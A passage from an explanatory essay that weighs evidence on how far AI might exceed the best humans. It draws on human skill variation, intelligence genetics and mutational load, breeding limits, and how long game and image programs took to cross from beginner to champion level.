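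In a later paper, *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort distributions of individual output into pure power laws, log-normal curves, curves with an exponential tail, and symmetrical or nearly symmetrical curves. They link each type to a different cause. The 2012 test compared only a power law with a normal curve, so its result was good evidence against the normal curve but left the other possibilities open. The type of distribution affects the size of the gap at the top, because an exponential tail thins out much faster than a power law.

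### The programmer who is ten times better

The belief that programmers differ enormously goes back to an experiment meant to compare two ways of debugging. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) describes a test of whether programmers find errors faster at a live terminal than by handing in requests and waiting two hours for the results. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a maze. They each debugged one program at the terminal and the other by request.

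The terminal was faster, but the programmers differed from one another much more than the two methods did. One needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and another needed 6, a ratio of 28 to one. The ratio for writing the maze program was 25 to one. The longest finished algebra program was about six times the length of the shortest.

Prechelt (1999) went back to the original data in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. The 28-to-one ratio combines people who worked at the terminal with people who had to wait, and the recorded hours included the waiting. Within a single group, the largest ratio is 14 to one. Three of the programmers had written in assembly language, a laborious notation close to the machine's own instructions, and two of them took the longest of all. Without these three programmers, the ratio falls to 9.5 to one.

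So a difference of about ten to one remains, but it is between the best and worst of a handful of people. Prechelt objects to any comparison of best and worst, because with enough participants somebody will always take even longer. He prefers to split a group into a faster and a slower half and compare the typical member of each.

He did this with a much larger collection of experiments, in which 614 people worked on 61 tasks. The typical member of the slower half usually took less than twice as long as the typical member of the faster half, though the gap was wider for tasks that involved writing programs. The ratio between the slowest and fastest quarters was typically two or three. A field study by DeMarco and Lister of 166 professional developers from 35 organizations gave a ratio of 1.9 between the halves. The standard deviation of working time was about half the average. This is close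 to Hunter and colleagues' figure for output in complex jobs, although time and output are different quantities.

Prechelt thinks the differences among working programmers may be larger, because most of his participants were computer science students, whose training is more uniform. In many of the experiments, people could stop before their work was complete and correct, so some of the fast times may reflect carelessness. Luck also affects the times, because a good programmer can lose a whole afternoon to one obscure error.

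Another of Prechelt's data sets, discussed in *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Among people who wrote the same program in Java, the slowest took 63 hours and the fastest 3.8, a ratio of about 17. The ratio is 2.55 between the 75th and 25th percentiles, and 3.7 between the 90th and 50th. The last kind of comparison is the most useful for judging how far a machine has to go from average to excellent, and it supports a factor of about four rather than 28.

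All these studies timed tasks that most participants could finish. They therefore leave out problems that only the best programmers can solve, where no ratio of working times can be calculated because the other programmers never finish.

### How much of the spread is learning

People who excel at something have usually practised it for years, so a wide spread in skill need not mean a wide spread in talent. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies of performance and deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve a skill. Practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variance in performance (the square of the standard deviation) for games, 21 per cent for music, 18 per cent for sports, 4 per cent for education and less than 1 per cent for professions.

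A share of 26 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so a player who has practised one standard deviation more than average should play about half a standard deviation better than average. The other 74 per cent includes the quality of teaching, the age at which people started, luck on the day and mistakes in remembering how many hours they practised, as well as talent.

Restricted samples probably also lower the shares explained by practice. Studies of a profession compare people who have already had years of training, so practice can explain only the differences that remain among them. If a study compared surgeons with untrained people, training would account for nearly all of the difference in surgical skill. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that practice alone does not separate the best from the good, but weak evidence of how much of the gap between untrained people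 and experts comes from training.

In *Two Explanations for Variation in Human Abilities*, Matthew Barnett (2019) considers how people with such similar brains can differ so much in skill. One explanation is that competence is different from the ability to learn. Two people who learn almost equally well will differ greatly in chess skill if only one of them has studied the game. His other explanation matches Katja Grace's point about working and faulty copies of the same machine.

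In a well-known example of early training, László Polgár and his wife taught their three daughters chess from early childhood. Judit became one of the ten best players in the world, Susan became women's world champion, and Sofia became an international master but never a grandmaster. All three became far stronger than ordinary players, though Judit was clearly stronger than Sofia. But three sisters with the same parents cannot show how much of their success was inherited.

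Barnett's two explanations have different consequences for machines. To the extent that experts are ahead because they have learned more, a machine that learns only as well as an average person could still surpass the average expert if it has something to learn from, since it can train for longer than anyone lives. If faults explain the gap, more training may not help a machine that performs at the average level, and its builder has to find out what is wrong with it.

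### Whether more ability keeps paying at the top

The AI researcher François Chollet claimed in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that the benefits of ability diminish as ability rises. He accepts that a person with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed than one with an IQ of 70, but he sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact on their field than someone with an IQ of 130. He points out that many important scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s. If he is right, a machine somewhat more intelligent than the best people might achieve little more than they do.

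The scientists' scores are weak evidence, because so few people score near 170. If IQ follows the bell curve that far out, about 180 million people worldwide score at least 130, and only about 12,000 of them score at least 170. Even if each of those 12,000 were a thousand times as likely as the rest of the group to become a great scientist, they would make up only about one in sixteen of the group's great scientists. A fair test has to start with people whose ability is known and track what they achieve.

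The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, gave American 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for students about to leave school. The exam was hard enough to separate children who would all have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age. Researchers then followed the high scorers for decades. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and Benbow, 2010) compared people within the top 1 per cent in mathematical ability. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and produced more scientific publications and patents than those in the bottom quarter.

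This is evidence against a threshold at an IQ of about 130, since nearly everyone in the comparison was above it. It does not prove that ability alone caused the differences in outcomes. A child with an exceptional score may get better courses and more encouragement, which could enlarge a small initial advantage (the Matthew effect). The outcomes also favour people who choose science, since a count of patents would miss the achievements of a gifted child who became a judge.

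Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, compared test scores with later outcomes such as education, income and health, using four long-term studies in Britain and the United States with 48,558 participants. Higher ability generally went with better outcomes, and they found no level above which more ability became useless or harmful to any practically important degree. Samples of this kind represent the general population well but include few people with extremely high scores. On a normal curve, only about 65 of the 48,558 would have an IQ above 145.

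A Swedish study, *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), seems to support Chollet. It compared the wages of 59,387 men with their scores on the ability test for military service. Average ability rose with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

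But this study groups people by wage and then compares their ability, so it answers a different question from Chollet's. Suppose pay rises steadily with ability, except that a few employees, chosen at random, win a lottery that makes them the highest earners in the country. The top earners will then have only average ability, even though each extra point of ability still raises a worker's expected pay. The Swedish result is therefore poor evidence that ability stops helping, though it is good evidence that something other than measured ability, such as luck or family background, decides who gets the highest wages.

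Wages are also an imprecise measure of what people produce. Shockley noticed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 per cent more than the average one while publishing ten times as much. Pay could therefore plateau even if the quality of the work does not.

### Past the last person in the sample

The useful finding for conclusion A, that machines can reach the level of the best people, is that a researcher's output may be the product of several factors. If Zener's model is roughly right, a machine that is average on all three factors need only double each to match the most productive researcher. If a machine's strengths are as uneven as those of current AI systems, the weakest factor matters more. A system that reads everything and writes well but cannot recognize a worthwhile result would gain little from reading and writing better. The differences among people therefore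 make A more plausible for a task when the machine is reasonably good at every part of it.

To support conclusion B, that machines can exceed that level, researchers would have to extend a fitted curve past the most productive person in the sample, where the curves differ. Under Zener's assumptions, nobody can publish more than eight times the average, because he gave each factor a maximum. But Shockley's data also look roughly log-normal, and a log-normal curve has no maximum. Even if the data favoured Zener's curve, its maximum would apply to people with human memories and working hours, and engineers can give a machine more of both.

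## Why people differ: brains, genes and the limits of a population

In the argument for superhuman machines, the similarity of human brains suggests that a small change in design can bring a large gain in ability. If so, the brains of the most able people might differ from others in some fairly simple way that AI developers could hope to copy. Researchers have looked for such a difference in brain size and genes.

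### Brain size and test scores

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which studies to include and how to combine them, so the team repeated the calculation in many ways and got results from 0.10 to 0.37. The first study to use MRI scans had reported 0.51, but early studies often exaggerate effects.

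A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size accounts for about 6 per cent (0.24 squared) of the variance in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score three or four IQ points above average.

Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found a similar correlation of 0.276 between total brain volume and general ability in 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Five measures of grey and white matter, used in place of total volume, together explained about 6 per cent of the variance in ability. Across 48 regions of the cortex, the average correlation with general ability was about 0.12. The strongest correlation for any brain region was about 0.26, for the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

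Brain size alone does not seem to produce ability. Men's brains are on average 1.41 standard deviations larger than women's, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. If volume produced ability at the rate its correlation with intelligence suggests, men would be ahead by about 0.39 standard deviations (1.41 × 0.276), or 6 IQ points. According to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other features of the brain's structure and connections probably compensate for size.

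AI Impacts suggests that if people became much smarter by using more energy for thinking, that would be a sign that scaling up a machine brings large gains. Brain size offers a rough version of this test. The average brain volume in UK Biobank was about 1,170 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111, so a brain of twice the average size would be 10.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between brain size and intelligence were entirely causal and held that far out, a person with such a brain would score about 44 IQ points above average. But nobody has a brain that large, and the comparison between men and women is a good reason to doubt that the correlation is entirely causal.

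### Thousands of small genetic effects

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, Stephen Hsu (2014) gives IQ correlations of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.05 for adoptive siblings raised together. He concludes that genes probably account for more than half of the variance among people with good environments, but notes that estimates can be much lower among people who experienced poverty, malnutrition or poor schooling.

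Researchers look for the genes involved by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people at millions of places where the code varies. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, report that even the most influential common variants each explain less than 0.05 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability. A polygenic score adds up thousands of these tiny effects. The leading score for intelligence predicts about 5 per cent of the variance among adults. A score based on years of schooling predicts up to 9 per cent, because it uses data from three million people, more than ten times as many as the intelligence score. Lin and Plomin combined the two scores and predicted 12 per cent of the variance among British twins in early adulthood.

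Part of that prediction does not come from the effects of a person's own genes. Parents who pass on a variant also provide the home, and people tend to have children with partners similar to themselves. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares each sibling with the family average. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, chance decided which of them inherited the extra copy, so the home they share cannot explain a link between that copy and a higher score.

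The researchers had data on about 178,000 siblings, but only about 28,000 had cognitive scores. Genetic effects on cognitive ability were 22 per cent smaller within families than in the population, with a margin of error from 6 to 37 per cent. The heritability due to common variants fell from 0.24 to 0.14, and the effects on years of education shrank by 47 per cent. According to *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, such reductions are most notable for social and behavioural traits.

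These results give AI developers very little to copy. Any genetic gap between an average physicist and a great one comes from thousands of differences whose workings are mostly unknown. The two brains may be similar, but we have no reason to think that one simple improvement separates them.

### Grace's broken machines

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) goes further and argues that the similarity of human brains implies very little about how hard it is to improve a machine. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which its owner can fix in an afternoon because somebody has already done the design work. Someone building a car at home might look at the yard and conclude that once their own car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as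 fast as the best of them, when it might still be two centuries of design work away.

The smartest people may likewise have fewer defects in a design that everyone shares. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet nobody expected machines that outperformed dead people to quickly outperform living ones. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. She agreed and replied that similar structure is therefore not enough.

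Grace thinks that harmful mutations could cause much of the variation. Each generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes some of the old ones because their carriers have fewer children. The number of slightly harmful mutations a person carries is their mutational load. Suppose that each child gains one new mutation on average and that selection removes 2 per cent of the existing ones per generation. The average load will settle at about 50, since 2 per cent of 50 is one. Chance partly determines which mutations a child inherits, so loads will differ, and about two thirds of people will carry between 43 and 57.

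The calculation does not depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would differ in ability whether improvement was easy or nearly impossible, so these differences are poor evidence of how hard it is. Grace allows that they would be better evidence if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

The reader who objected to the comparison with dead brains also suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of their own design. Grace answered that builders work hard on their best systems and are unlikely to leave faults that are easy to fix. This assumes that builders can recognize the faults, which they may not be able to do in a technology they do not fully understand.

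She objects to the idea that machines will pass quickly from the average to the best human level, but she considers AI far beyond human abilities likely. Mutational load gives a reason to expect that abilities beyond those of the best people are possible. In the example with an average of 50 mutations, even the luckiest of eight billion people would carry about a dozen.

### Rare faults and common variants

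If mutational load matters, people with more rare, damaging variants should do worse on tests. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* tested this in 321,843 UK Biobank participants. Those who carried a larger number of rare variants that cut a protein short or alter its composition had, on average, less education, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. The effects were strongest in genes that people can rarely lose without harm. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* similarly reports that the more strongly selection acts against broken copies of a gene, the more such a copy lowers a person's reasoning score.

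An earlier study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no such link, but the UK Biobank result is much better evidence. The earlier study used two small groups of people and a chip that read about 36,000 rare variants and missed many that full sequencing would have found.

*A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* compared 1,409 people from the top 0.03 per cent in intelligence with 3,253 people from the general population. The study describes the first group as having IQs above 170, although the top 0.03 per cent begins at about 151 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. The researchers found no protein-altering variant that reliably distinguished the two groups. Among the weaker statistical associations, fewer rare variants were linked to very high intelligence than chance would predict. This fits a hypothesis from *Genetics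 and intelligence differences* that many different mutations can each disrupt the development of intelligence, while high intelligence requires everything to work right.

However, rare faults probably do not explain most of the genetic variation. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Averaged over 34 traits and diseases, the genomes accounted for about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from family studies. Variants with a frequency below 1 per cent accounted for 20 of those 88 percentage points, and more common variants accounted for the rest. A newsletter article, *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, attributes about 85 per cent of the total to common variants in two of the data sets it reviews. The figure for cognitive ability may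 differ from these averages.

A variant that millions of healthy people carry is unlikely to break anything essential. Common variants are more like slightly different settings of a machine than broken parts, so Grace's mutations explain only some of the spread. But her conclusion about engineering does not depend on those mutations, because a builder who does not have a machine of the human design cannot repair its faults or adjust its settings.

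### How far helpful variants could add up

If ability depends on thousands of small genetic differences, nobody has inherited the best version of every one. A simple model gives an idea of how much room for improvement this leaves. In the model, 10,000 independent variants each affect ability by the same amount, and each is equally likely to help or hurt. A helpful version counts as +1 and a harmful one as −1, so the average person's total is zero.

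Each variant contributes a variance of 1, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. A person with every helpful version would have a total of 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above average. The best of eight billion people, at a little over 6 standard deviations, would have a total of about 630. That person would have about 5,315 of the helpful versions, or 53 per cent, and 4,685 harmful ones.

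The probability of reaching the maximum by chance is one half multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about one in 10 to the power 3,010.

Hsu uses essentially this calculation. He places the mathematician John von Neumann at about 6 standard deviations above average, or 600 extra helpful variants, and believes that some possible genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal person. In this model, the top of the human range depends on the size of the population, not on the limits of the brain, so a larger population would have a slightly higher top.

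Even if the model is right, the figure of 100 depends on an uncertain estimate of the number of variants. The maximum in standard deviations is the square root of that number, so 1,000 variants rather than 10,000 would give a maximum of about 32. Hsu estimated the number of variants by counting how many more genetic differences separate two people as the gap in their abilities grows. He found about 40 per standard deviation, but random fluctuations in the data were larger than that.

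He also suspects that the less common version of a variant usually lowers ability. In his example, the less common version has a frequency of 10 per cent at each of 10,000 places, so the average person has 1,000 harmful versions, with a standard deviation of about 32. Removing all 1,000 would then raise ability by 32 standard deviations rather than 100.

Differences in upbringing, schooling and luck reduce the figure again, because they widen the spread of scores without making the genetic effects any larger. If additive genetic effects account for half the variance in scores, 100 genetic standard deviations equal about 71 standard deviations of test scores (100 times the square root of 0.5). If they account for 14 per cent, as sibling comparisons estimate for common variants, the figure is about 37. All these figures are still far above 6.

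### Where the addition must fail

The model assumes that each variant has the same effect whatever else is in the genome. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) notes that geneticists now commonly take this for granted. Twin studies give it some support. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so if the effects of variants simply add up, the correlation between identical twins should be twice as high. Across many traits, it is roughly that much higher. But much of the research has been on height, which may be unusually additive.

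Hsu explains well why adding up the effects of individual gene variants works for differences among people. If two variants each occur in one person in ten, only one person in a hundred carries both, so any interaction between them contributes little to the variation in the population. He accepts that genes interact in complicated ways inside every organism. But a genome near the maximum would differ from everyone else's at thousands of places, and effects measured in ordinary genomes might not hold in it.

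Even a slight interaction could make the extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose that someone who should be *x* standard deviations above average by simple addition reaches only *x* − *x*²/100. When *x* is 2, the loss is only 0.04, so studies of ordinary people could not easily distinguish this curve from a straight line. When *x* is 6, the person still reaches 5.64. But ability would peak at 25 standard deviations, when *x* is 50, and would be back to average when *x* is 100.

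Trade-offs are another reason to expect failure. A variant that raised ability without doing harm should have spread if able people had more surviving children. Some helpful variants may have stayed uncommon because they do harm elsewhere, perhaps by reducing fertility or resistance to disease. Small harms that a person can tolerate one at a time might be fatal in the thousands, so someone with every variant that raises test scores might not survive.

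These objections mean that the figure of 100 standard deviations can't be taken literally. But they don't show that the limit is 6, the level of the best living person, because that level depends on how many people there are.

### Breeding past the starting range

Plant and animal breeders have tested how far selection can change a population. In a maize experiment that began in Illinois in the late nineteenth century, researchers bred one strain from the plants with the most oil and another from those with the least. According to the geneticist James Crow, quoted by Hsu, the two strains differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation after more than 100 generations. Oil content in the high strain was still rising, and the variation available for selection did not seem to be running out.

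The 32 standard deviations are the gap between two strains that researchers bred in opposite directions, so the high strain is less than 32 standard deviations above the starting average. It is still far outside the range of the original plants. Measuring the best plant in the first field would not have shown how far its descendants could exceed it.

Hsu reports that wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, while domestic ones lay almost one a day. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders are close to the limit for that way of producing eggs, but this limit is about thirty times the wild rate. Laying so many eggs also often weakens hens' bones, because eggshells take calcium from the skeleton.

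The breeding experiments on oil content and egg counts are good evidence that a population's best member need not be near the limit of its species. They are weaker evidence about how far intelligence could go, because thinking is more complex than either trait and no comparable experiment exists for human intelligence. A breeder would also have trouble measuring intelligence beyond the range of existing tests.

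### What a brain has to work with

The body also limits the brain. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. For most of human history people had to find that energy in scarce food, so a somewhat better brain might not have been worth the extra energy it needed. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which limits the brain's size at birth, although the brain grows a great deal afterwards. Nerve signals are slow, so a much larger brain would take longer to coordinate its parts.

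Machines have physical limits of their own, but not the ones that energy, birth and signal speed place on human brains. Engineers can supply a computer with a million times the power a brain uses, house it in a building and connect its parts with signals that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. If any of those three limits stopped human ability from rising further, we have no reason to expect machines to stop at the same level.

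However, removing these constraints does not create ability. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and a sperm whale's about six times as much, yet neither animal can do algebra. More hardware helps only if a system's method can use it. A faster computer improves a chess program that looks ahead, because the program can examine more lines of play in the time allowed, but it does not improve a program that takes its moves from a fixed list.

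## How long game and image programs took to pass from beginner to champion

Chess programs that look ahead improved as computers got faster, but they took about half a century to go from beginner to champion. For a handful of tasks, AI Impacts has estimated such crossing times, the time machines took to go from beginner or average human level to the best human level. These times are evidence on whether machines will exceed the best people soon after reaching the average, as conclusion C claims. The programs' performance after they beat the champions is more direct evidence on ceilings.

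| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program at beginner level, 1957 | A program with a higher rating than any human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Better than a human beginner, by 1987 | A win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Better than a beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | Six draws with the world champion, 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | A win over a new player, 1998 | A win over a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
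| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | Better than untrained people, 2012 | Better than one trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (diagnosis from photographs of the eye) | Slightly below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | About 10 in the study, 20 by its dates |

### Where each crossing starts and ends

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) has a shaky starting point, a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives a 1957 program an Elo rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's, without a source. The end date of 2006 is firmer. That year the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, above Garry Kasparov's best rating of 2851 and the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen later set. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 win against Kasparov as the end date, because winning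 one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall.

A beginner is also far weaker than the average tournament player, who is rated about 1500. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631. Programs took 22 years to get from there to Rybka, less than half the time in the table. Even 22 years may be too long or too short, since the list covered programs on ordinary computers. In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov on special hardware, the top program on the list was rated only 2418.

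*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely entered human tournaments. The climb from beginner to champion ended in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence that AlphaGo was stronger, but a version DeepMind revealed that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, odds of about eight to one. Under Elo's rule, these odds are multiplied by the May version's odds against Ke Jie, so the October version would have been the favourite against him even if the May version could beat him in only just over 11 per cent of games.

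AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and describes them as somewhat unreliable. It puts the end of the crossing at a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. Those draws show that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, not that it was better.

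The 20-year figure for StarCraft is weaker still. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on private conversations with people who write programs for this strategy video game. The end date is that of a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who seems to have ranked thirteenth in that year's championship series. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a later game than the one used for the start date, and its strength relative to people depends on how fast the rules let it give commands. The period therefore ends at a high professional level, and Korzekwa does not claim that AlphaStar was better than the best human.

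The short crossing in the table is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which a program has five guesses at the right category for each image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people, whose median error rate was 19 per cent. The trained mark is the 5.1 per cent error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. The program AlexNet reached 15.3 per cent in 2012, and a Microsoft program reached 4.5 per cent in 2015. Hardly anyone practises this task seriously, so a champion might do much better than the annotator.

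Different definitions of beginner and champion give a different result. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* sets the beginner's error rate at about twice the human rate and the superhuman rate at half the human rate, and finds that programs went from one to the other between 2013 and 2017. It also estimates that limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, took 18 years, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to one in 2015 that nobody can expect to beat. But Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, so the progress from beginner to champion may have taken little more than half that time.

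Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson averages the results of 14 ophthalmologists, who caught 82 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 95 per cent of healthy eyes. A 1996 program caught 88.4 per cent of cases but cleared only 83.5 per cent of healthy eyes. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5 per cent and cleared 93.4 per cent, matching a panel of eight ophthalmologists. Johnson estimates that AI took about ten years to cross the human range, though the two programs are twenty years apart. The 1996 program was already close to the specialists, so neither figure measures how long AI took to go from beginner to expert.

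### Chess and Go after the champions lost

After 2006, chess programs kept improving beyond the level of the best human, but somewhat more slowly than before. The top rating on the Swedish list rose about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, and about 48 a year from then until 2020, when it reached 3573.

Progress in chess programs sometimes stalled. Between 2003 and 2005 the leading program gained only 17 points and reached 2808, just short of Kasparov's best rating. An observer could have taken this for a ceiling near the top of the human range, but Rybka then added 94 points on the same computer. The top rating stayed around 3230 from 2008 to 2012, then rose by more than 300 points. In both cases, a few years with little progress were poor evidence of a ceiling.

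In 2020, the developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, added a neural network to judge positions, which hand-written rules had done until then. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports that the new version gained 130 Elo points over the previous one. Even if hand-written rules were near their limit, chess programs could still improve by using a new method.

More recent gains are smaller but steady. Stockfish's developers claim that Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 rating points over its predecessor, Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18 up to 46 each, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, up to 44. The independent tester Stefan Pohl gives the programs more time per move and finds gains of about 30 rating points per version. In his results from November 2026, Stockfish 19 scored 63 per cent in 3,000 games against Stockfish 16, which was three years older.

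It is harder to say how far these programs are above the best human. Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks ratings among programs no longer correspond to human ones. The scale can also shift between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with rearranged starting positions and at 3829 in another. Subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from either number would not give a meaningful measure of the program's lead over him.

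The gap between program and champion is easier to grasp as a time handicap. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11 could match the human chess champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. The estimate did not come from a match, and Stockfish has since gained several hundred rating points by its developers' count.

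Top human chess players have also improved a little, because they study with the programs. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and say that AI has arguably improved human play. But Carlsen's peak rating is only 31 points above Kasparov's.

Go has a much shorter record. The October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie five months earlier, which by Elo's rule puts it about 360 points higher. Grace follows Go only to 2020 and finds that programs kept improving until then. Both games are clear evidence for conclusion B, since programs in each kept improving past the level of the best human.

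### When the task runs out

Draughts did reach a task ceiling. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and they produced a strategy that never loses. The game has about 500 billion billion positions, too many to examine one by one. They first computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, starting with one piece and covering 39 trillion positions in all. They then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions with known results. They could skip many lines because one good reply is enough to refute a bad move.

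The best human, Tinsley, was very close to perfect by this measure. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and a perfect player would have lost none. A program can still get better at beating weaker opponents by steering them into positions where they are likely to make mistakes, but the proof does not provide a method for doing that.

Nobody has solved chess, but draws are replacing wins in games between the best programs. In a 2020 championship final between two programs, 73 of the 100 games were draws and Black never won (Chessprogramming wiki, *TCEC Season 19*). Pohl uses openings designed to reduce draws, and still found that 63.4 per cent of 27,000 games were drawn. White won 9,835 and Black won 40. A program almost never wins unless the opening has favoured it, so the tests mainly measure how well it exploits an advantage or survives a disadvantage that the tester has set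 up.

Draughts players had adopted a similar remedy. They found the normal starting position boring, so tournaments chose the first three moves at random. In both games, stronger players could still show they were better after organizers made the task harder. Chess programs may therefore be nearly as good as possible at avoiding defeat from the normal starting position, but still some way from perfect play in difficult positions.

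The ceiling on ImageNet scores comes partly from the labels. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that around 6 per cent of them are wrong, and that a program from the 2016 contest had an error rate of 3.3 per cent. A program's error rate can fall below 6 per cent because one of its five guesses may match a wrong label. The 2016 program was at fault in only 43 per cent of its errors. The rest, about 1.9 of the 3.3 percentage points, came from labels that were wrong, nearly synonymous with the program's answer or attached to something inconspicuous in the picture. A program with perfect vision might therefore not have scored much better.

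The tests for diabetic retinopathy have a similar limit, because the correct answer is whatever a group of specialists agrees on. A program that spotted disease the whole group had missed would be marked wrong. Such a test can show that a program is better than an individual specialist, but not that it is better than the group.

### Alexander's attempt to explain the slow crossings

The long climbs from beginner to champion seem to contradict Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale with a lot of room above them. The blogger Scott Alexander had found it convincing, partly because of Go. In 1997, the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. No program had beaten a professional on even terms as late as September 2015, yet AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AI Impacts' data then persuaded Alexander that the climb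 from mediocre to best usually takes decades. He tried to reconcile the data with Yudkowsky's picture in a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*.

He begins with Grace's idea of mutational load, which he says may explain why people differ, but not why their differences look so large compared with the gap between people and mice.

Alexander next considers the idea that brains are bad at chess because they evolved for other things. He compares a chess player to a child whose expensive gaming computer runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which will be slow however powerful the computer is. On this view, small differences in how well people adapt their brains to chess could produce enormous differences in play, while people should be much closer in ability at tasks their brains evolved for. Alexander rejects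 the idea because driving relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve for, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. But this was his impression in 2017, not a measurement. Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet in three years, which fits the idea better, although that task also tests whether people know the names of many dog breeds.

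Alexander then suggests that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that their average falls within the human range. A 2002 poker program supports this. Its unusual style confused most human players, but one professional beat it by exploiting its inability to learn from an opponent's habits. Alexander still finds it surprising that the average lands in the human range so often. A good answer from one of his readers is that people only stage contests that both sides might win.

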